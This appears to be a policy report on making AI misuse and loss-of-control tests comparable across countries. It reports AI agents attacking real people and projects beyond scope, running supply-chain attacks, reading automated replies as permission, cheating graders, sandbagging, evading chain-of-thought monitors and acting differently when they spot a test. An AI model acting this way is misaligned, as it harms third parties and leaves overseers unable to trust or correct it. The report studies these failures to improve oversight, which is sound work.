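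Neither company puts a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", so both policies leave it to judgement whether an uplift of 1.42 times counts. The definitions can also change, as when Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Even so, results from April and June may refer to slightly different thresholds.

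Companies also act on different degrees of certainty. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Less than four weeks later, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. By then, experts had seen Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Another government would need to know whether a developer had shown that a model reached a given level or only could not rule it out.

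Much of the evidence behind these decisions is expert judgement. In September Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found that the CB-2 conclusion rested mostly on red-teaming, in which people probe the model for dangerous abilities. A second tester could not easily repeat this without people with similar expertise.

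A common scale would therefore have to specify the type of user, the harm, the baseline and the standard of proof. It would also need a cyber threshold that more than one company accepts. Even if countries agreed on all this, they could still disagree about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI would stop development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 by extending its existing safeguards to more uses and advising policymakers.

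### Testing the safeguards

Testers usually measure a model's capability with its safeguards off, so the result describes what users could do if every safeguard failed. To learn how often the safeguards fail, testers need people to try to break them.

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made eight attempts would get through at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the 91.5% figure seems to cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses filters, account monitoring and a more cautious setting for users it considers risky. A test of the whole system would have to measure how much harmful help a skilled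 attacker gets, and how long the company takes to notice and close the account.

OpenAI tests new models against old jailbreaks and uses automated attacks to find more. The results depend on how skilled the attackers are, so a high refusal rate may reflect a weak attack. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a shared rating system for jailbreaks, which could become part of a common standard.

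Safeguards can also block legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow some defensive security work at launch, and it gives vetted testers access to advanced functions that ordinary users don't get. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July and turned to a Chinese model for its defence. Testers should therefore count wrongly refused requests and state which version of the product they tested. For example, the cyber results OpenAI published for Astra come from a configuration for defenders, not the one most customers use.

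### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. The filters and account checks run on the developer's computers, and users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing. A refusal rate of 91.5% measured before release would therefore be almost useless for judging the risk of misuse a week later.

The capability test has to change for open-weight models. OpenAI's framework says testers should include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) if the company plans to release the weights. The release decision also has to depend more on the test result, because a developer that has underestimated a model can add a filter after release only if the model runs on its own servers. This is a good reason to require a wider margin below the threshold for open-weight models.

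The strongest counterargument is that publishing a model gives an attacker little extra help if an equally capable one is already available for download, even though both would show large uplift against the tools of 2021. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards on similar grounds if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. The argument is sound for a single release, but if every developer used it, each release would make the next one easier to justify. A common test should probably report uplift against both a fixed baseline and the models already available.

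Common rules have some support in China as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, recommends comparable, reviewable safety evaluations and better coordinated governance of open models. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, it recommends that developers set capability thresholds before deployment.

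### What testers have to keep back

Parts of a misuse test are dangerous to publish, even though a fully public test would be the easiest to check. A good set of biology questions focuses on the steps where attackers fail, and the marking scheme contains the answers. Before publishing their paper, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of doing so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, had a representative on that board.

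Cyber tests can uncover new security flaws while they run. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model found and exploited two more that nobody had known about. Publishing the full test record before the maintainers had fixed those two would have shown attackers how to exploit them. Publishing a test can also make it less useful, even when its contents are harmless. OpenAI built the V8 test because Astra had scored 100% on an older public test, and the company worried that the material had been in the model's training data.

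The nuclear weapons risk is even harder to test. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult the US government about the risk. Either other countries would then have to trust a result without seeing the test, or the United States would have to share weapons knowledge to prove that a model lacks it.

Companies also have less defensible reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports to protect them as well as public safety, though the company promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. A common standard could require testers to publish the method, the type of user, the baseline and the results in full, along with harmless sample questions, while the real questions stay confidential and change regularly. Governments that cannot see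 those questions would still need someone they trust to check them.

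## What would a common test for loss of control have to measure?

Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control, so testers look for the conditions that would produce one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For that to happen, a model would have to be able to keep operating against its developer's wishes and try to do so, and the people and software overseeing it would have to miss the attempt or respond too late. A common test should report on ability, tendency and oversight separately, because a model that could escape but never tries needs different remedies from one that keeps trying and fails.

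These conditions describe a single model acting against its overseers. Gruetzemacher also includes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them. Each model in such a group could pass its own test, so a standard would also need some tests of groups.

### Whether a model could act outside control

A model that works for many hours without help can do a lot before anyone checks on it. If it can also copy itself to outside computers, it can survive a shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published one set of tests for self-replication skills (RepliBench) and another for breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which testers run an agent.

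Skill at AI research matters because a model could use it to speed up the development of more capable successors, or to sabotage the safety research it was supposed to help with. Setting a threshold for this skill is hard because developers want their models to be good at research, so a high score isn't alarming in itself.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for long tasks, although its values for the newest models are disputed. More direct evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a route for attackers to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents received an objective but no advice on how to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median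 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By the formula used for The Last Ones, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

The models had some advantages that a real intruder would lack. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' security features was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the agents an easier start than AISI had intended. But AISI considers the result a minimum, since bigger budgets or better tools could improve it. The same point weakens any conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. AISI has found in other work that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears, so a failure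 shows only that the agent could not do the task within the budget it was given.

AISI had told the agents to attack, so Zero Energy provides no evidence about what they would do uninstructed.

### Whether it tends to

AISI got some evidence about that by accident. From 25 to 28 July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

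AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies the following split:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The widely quoted figure of 10 in 122 is therefore an average across very different models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

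The conditions also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the limits. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. But AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed.

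Anthropic later replayed the attack on the open-source project from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% and the 21% measure different things, but the gap shows how much a rate can depend on where the tester starts the test, so a standard would have to specify the starting point.

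AISI's follow-up study suggests that simply asking a model whether an action is acceptable doesn't work as a test, though it would be much simpler to run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) put models back into a simulated version of the July task and edited their notes on earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. With enough edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

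Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between the models' answers and their actions in just three models.

### The Astra simulation

AISI based its next test on the July events. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on instead of attacking the target directly. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 model-written scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet appears to be available. Other models simulated everything outside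 the agent's environment, so the agent could not reach any real system.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. The rate depended heavily on the instructions. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

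OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ranks the same two models in the opposite order. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because Astra may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. But if one country adopted the first test and another the second, they would reach opposite conclusions about whether the new model was safer.

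The two AISI results are mainly useful for comparing models, or instructions, under the same conditions. They are not failure rates for products in use, which would have to be measured on ordinary tasks with the usual safeguards on. AISI switched off filters that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, chose difficult tasks and, for the Astra test, told the scenario-writing model what tends to provoke such attacks. For a similar reason, Eurasia Review warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate. The figures are not an upper limit either, because some Astra runs reached their maximum length before the attack was finished.

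### How many clean runs would be enough?

Suppose a later model went through the same 122 runs without a single unsanctioned action. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

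For 122 runs this is about 2.5%, so a developer that saw no failures in those runs could not rule out that its model fails once in every 40 tasks.

A tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the number of runs needed to about 47,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 might be too high for a popular product, because an agent given a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

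A test of 30,000 runs would cost roughly $5 million at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. A large developer could afford that, but a small country's institute could hardly afford it for every new model. Making the runs independent of one another is harder. In July, agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online, so one run directly affected the next. The runs also shared two networks and, in some cases, the same faulty prompt.

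Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one, even when no run affects another. Souly and colleagues ran each of their scenarios five times. If the outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the usual statistical correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so 500 runs would carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. With the same correlation, 30,000 runs of a single scenario would carry about as much as two. A tester therefore needs thousands of different realistic situations, and nobody seems to have a good way of checking that they resemble the ones a model will encounter in use.

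Records of past use offer larger samples. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched old transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search picked out. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 9.2 million would not give a reliable failure rate, because the model probably had no occasion to misbehave in most of those transcripts, and the review could find only what Claude recognised as a problem.

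### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring such awareness, points out that this recognition can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. The tester can't simply adjust the result without knowing the direction of the error.

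Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one evaluation. The share of transcripts in which the model recognised the test could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses one way to catch this, using a model that has learned to add a particular kind of note to its code when it recognises a test. If the notes appear but the chain of thought doesn't mention a test, the model has recognised it silently.

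Findings differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The same paper cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models, in which similar changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. The first experiment measured actions and the second measured answers, so the results may not conflict.

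Models' awareness that they are being tested is already making some results unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of one part of their study because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in that part, with no attacks in the transcripts they analysed, but they think this may be partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of another model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Hiding a test is hard. In an experiment published in April 2026, an agent inside one of AISI's sandboxes worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

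The July incident is the best reason to take misbehaviour in a simulation seriously, even when the model treated the simulation as harmless. Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas" and stated that they were part of the exercise. A model that mistakes reality for a test may do in reality whatever it does in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. This seems right, but good behaviour remains hard to interpret whenever the model treats the situation as a possible test.

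Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) mainly affects tests of ability. If a model can hide what it can do, a low score might not mean that it lacks the ability. OpenAI showed that Astra can sandbag undetected when pushed, but not that it tends to do so. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise where one team hid it and another looked for it. A standard could require a check for sandbagging before anyone relied on a low score.

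### Whether overseers would notice and stop it

Researchers can test oversight by instructing a model, in a closed environment, to attempt something forbidden during an ordinary task, and counting how often the monitoring system catches the attempt. AISI has run such adversarial tests on monitors for coding agents, and has probed frontier companies' internal monitors.

Testers should report a monitor's false alarm rate as well as the share of bad runs it catches. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, a million runs will contain 100 bad ones. The monitor will flag 95 of these, along with about 10,000 harmless runs, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 will be real. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore alerts. Testers should also report the time from the first bad action to the moment somebody stops the agent.

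The July incident gives one measurement of that time. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI found it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then shut everything down within an hour. Almost all of the delay was in noticing the behaviour, because nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

In the ten scenarios that provoked it most, Astra requested the operator's permission at least once in 82% of runs. The two older models never requested permission. A person reading Astra's requests would have had a chance to notice and refuse. Instead, every request received an automatic reply telling Astra to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this reply as approval.

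Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, and this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages in text that looks ordinary, and it stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

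A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when it is open but wrong. If a model writes that its targets are simulated, a monitor that accepts this will report nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues say that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own earlier incident for this reason. However, The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test. The two statements concern different incidents and perhaps different systems. An independent tester could check Anthropic's claim by running the company's monitors on the saved July transcripts.

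A common test would also have to measure whether people can stop an agent. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers keep the option of human takeover, rollback and shutdown for risks that are widespread and hard to reverse. A drill could show whether those options work and how long they take. The results would apply only to the organisation that ran the drill. They would not cover other people who run the model from published weights, with their own monitoring or none.

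### Can loss of control be tested at all?

Critics of testing think more and better tests won't solve the basic problem. *The Evaluation Differential* calls this problem a validity crisis, because a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. AISI says that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question", as Help Net Security quotes it. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, with newer models, AISI had the July incident. The earlier statement may have been accurate, but it did not predict what the next models would do.

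The main alternative is a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The simplest safety case argues that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. AISI published a template for this in 2024, using offensive cyber abilities as its example. Zero Energy makes that argument much harder for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. Its developer would have to argue instead that the model won't attack without instructions, or that overseers would catch it, and both claims are harder to prove.

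A safety case can cover things that a score leaves out, such as who monitors the model and what it can access. But safety cases are harder to compare between countries. Two governments can easily see that 29.2% is larger than 6.3%, but they may disagree about whether a long argument holds. The developer also usually writes the argument and has an interest in its conclusion.

Defenders of testing can point out that AISI found Astra's behaviour in a simulation, without harming anyone, and that one clear sentence removed most of it. That result could be used without a theory of the model's motives. AISI believes it can scale up the method considerably. Every safety case also depends on tests for its evidence, so bad tests would undermine its argument.

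Testing is better at finding danger than at ruling it out. One clear failure shows that a model can behave dangerously in some setting, while 30,000 clean runs support only a limited claim about situations like the ones tested. A common standard for loss of control could realistically give governments shared scenarios, comparable failure rates and agreed measures of oversight, but it couldn't certify that a model will stay under control. Governments would still have to judge the argument that it will, and keep checking whether that argument was out of date. AISI, for example, had judged the risk of leaving internet access on in its cyber tests acceptable for earlier models, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

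## When are two testers' results comparable, and who could set the standard?

AISI and OpenAI ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders because they put the models in different situations. Two testers can also disagree after running the same test on the same model, and outsiders often cannot find out why. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

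Some of those differences are probably due to chance. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right on a 100-question test, two testers using the same method would get scores more than five points apart about 43% of the time. In practice, chance differences are usually smaller, because models answer many questions the same way every time. The missing settings are the bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell whether a difference comes from chance, the method or the model.

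### What testers have to fix or disclose

A result is useful in another country only if the testers there know the following conditions, and ideally they will have used the same ones.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | One name can cover several versions, and some hosting companies run a compressed copy that performs worse |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
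| Harness | The same model can do much more with better tools or memory |
| Elicitation effort | A tester who spends weeks on prompts for one model and an hour on another favours the first |
| Budget | An agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens or time |
| Number of runs | A model that succeeds occasionally may look incapable in a single attempt |
| Scoring rule | Testers may treat partial success, cheating or repeated attempts differently |
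| Human baseline | "Better than humans" depends on which humans, and what tools they had |
| Leaked test items | A model may remember an answer from its training data or find it online |
| Uncertainty | Without an interval, readers may take a chance difference for a real one |

Most of these conditions appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance that the main international group of AI institutes has agreed on. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

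NAAIMES advises testers to use the same scoring rules whenever they compare models, but it allows prompts and settings to differ, because a model that does badly with one prompt may do much better with another. Adapting prompts to each model is especially important in misuse tests, because attackers will look for the prompts that work. Testers who adapt their prompts should do so on one set of questions and report results from another set that they haven't looked at. Otherwise they may end up with prompts that suit only the first set.

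Scoring rules can change a result even when testers agree on what the model did. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. A tester who reports the average will give it 30%. A second tester might count the task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which raises the expected score to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a third requires most of the five attempts to succeed, the expected score falls to about 16%. The second rule is suited to assessing the threat from a patient attacker who needs to get in only once, and the third to helping a customer who wants a reliable assistant.

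### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

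| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and none of the three rules is clearly right. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If it counts as success, the model gets credit for exploiting weaknesses in the test that wouldn't exist in a real job. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but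 based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

If governments had agreed on a capability threshold of 50 hours (an invented figure), GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two. Testers would need to agree on the rule before the test, or a developer could argue afterwards for whichever one kept its model below the threshold. They should also report the cheating rate separately, because breaking a test's rules to get a better score is relevant to loss of control whatever the model's time horizon.

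### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a top score for Astra of 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's top score rose to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

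OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness. A developer has an interest in a harness that makes its model look good, but Astra's results suggest that the complaint had merit, because the official harness greatly understated what the model could do.

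ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second score is usually more relevant to a misuse test, because attackers can use those features too. An institute that tested Astra only in a neutral harness could badly underestimate it, so testers depend on the developer to tell them which features matter.

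Publishing both scores doesn't stop people from mixing them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The human baseline also needs careful interpretation, because it leaves out people who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, but treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools because the human players had no such help.

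### What the institutes found when they tested together

Members of NAAIMES have run three joint exercises to find out how much such choices matter. The first took place in November 2024. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents, and nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. The network published the results of the third exercise in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full.

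In one half of that exercise, institutes tested two models in nine languages on tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file that contained hidden instructions to send private data to somebody else. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who knew the languages then graded it too.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two grading models disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. For most languages, the models were more lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The real disagreement may be larger, since the human graders could see the models' verdicts while making their own. The figures also exclude disagreements about how badly an agent had failed. If a person thought an agent had partly carried out a fraud and the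 grading model thought it had completed the fraud, the case counted as agreement because both had marked it as a fail.

The scoring rule made the agents' results hard to interpret. About 40% of runs in English counted as safe, and the best result for either agent in any language was about 57%. A few combinations of model and type of risk reached about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. But an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools, as well as by behaving dangerously. Two governments could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a model with a 40% pass rate was unsafe.

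In the other half, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two more models on public hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, reduced one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's, so a common temperature would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Faults in the simulated computers occurred in 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so some failures may have been due more to the test than to the model.

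Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt made almost no difference. That finding may already be out of date. The institute later allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and it warns that a low limit could understate the abilities of more capable models. A standard that fixed the 2025 limit would probably now produce misleadingly low scores.

The institutes were studying methods and didn't name the models, so the results are no basis for ranking products. But the exercise does show that careful testers who cooperate closely can still disagree. Singapore's institute took part in a later joint test, partly to explore why automated and human graders might disagree. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* suggests that differing opinions about a task and its context may be one reason. Clearer instructions to graders would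 help, but people in different countries may still disagree about what an agent should keep private.

### Who writes test standards now

NAAIMES has the most relevant experience, but its guidance does not yet cover most of the tests that Amodei and Altman asked for. It excludes agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of human uplift, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it does not cover how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces further work, especially on agents. According to AISI, NAAIMES members and companies were still discussing in February whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how harm would happen.

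The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The centre published a draft and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, and its practices are voluntary.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NAAIMES notes that the Code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result follows from the test), external validity (the result applies outside the test) and reproducibility (the result is the same when somebody repeats the test). These requirements don't specify which harness or scoring rule two testers should use.

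Formal standards usually come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work through national standards bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes technical standards. Both routes give more countries a say but tend to be slow. *Role of standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, warned that formal processes might not produce AI assurance standards quickly, openly or inclusively enough on their own. It also noted that users have to pay to read many industry standards.

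China does not belong to NAAIMES. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the World Internet Conference's report, whose contributors also included the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French organisation. The report found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. The report shows that Chinese and Western specialists can work together on the subject, though it doesn't set out a detailed test method.

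Roughly, the options compare as follows:

| Body | Speed | Expertise in testing frontier models | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | First guidance after 20 months | High, but uneven between members | Ten members, without China |
| NIST's AI centre | Fast, because one government decides | High | Weak outside the United States |
| EU Code of Practice | Fairly fast | Depends on outside experts | Strong within the EU |
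| ISO and IEC | Often several years | Limited, unless institutes and developers send staff | Broad, including the United States and China |
| ITU | Slow on contested subjects | Limited | Almost every country |
| Chinese institutes | Hard to judge from outside | Considerable, with support from companies | Strongest in China |

No single body does well in every column. The institutes could plausibly write and revise the technical methods, while a wider body adopts the more stable parts, such as definitions and reporting rules. Countries outside the network might reasonably object that they were being asked to approve other people's work. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Costa Rica's co-chair said that countries with the most computing power had more influence over which risks testers measured and which languages they covered, according to the United Nations' *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*,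 an unofficial transcript. She added that 118 countries were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions on AI.

### Legal duties to test or audit

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party assessment of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of its safety claims. Auditors need deep access to non-public information. They also need standards, and if the law doesn't set any, they may have to use the company's own policy.

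Amodei's June proposal would make testing by qualified third parties mandatory in the United States. It would replace arrangements like the one for METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it tells readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A legal duty could guarantee testers access and the right to publish, and could prevent developers from dropping testers whose findings they dislike.

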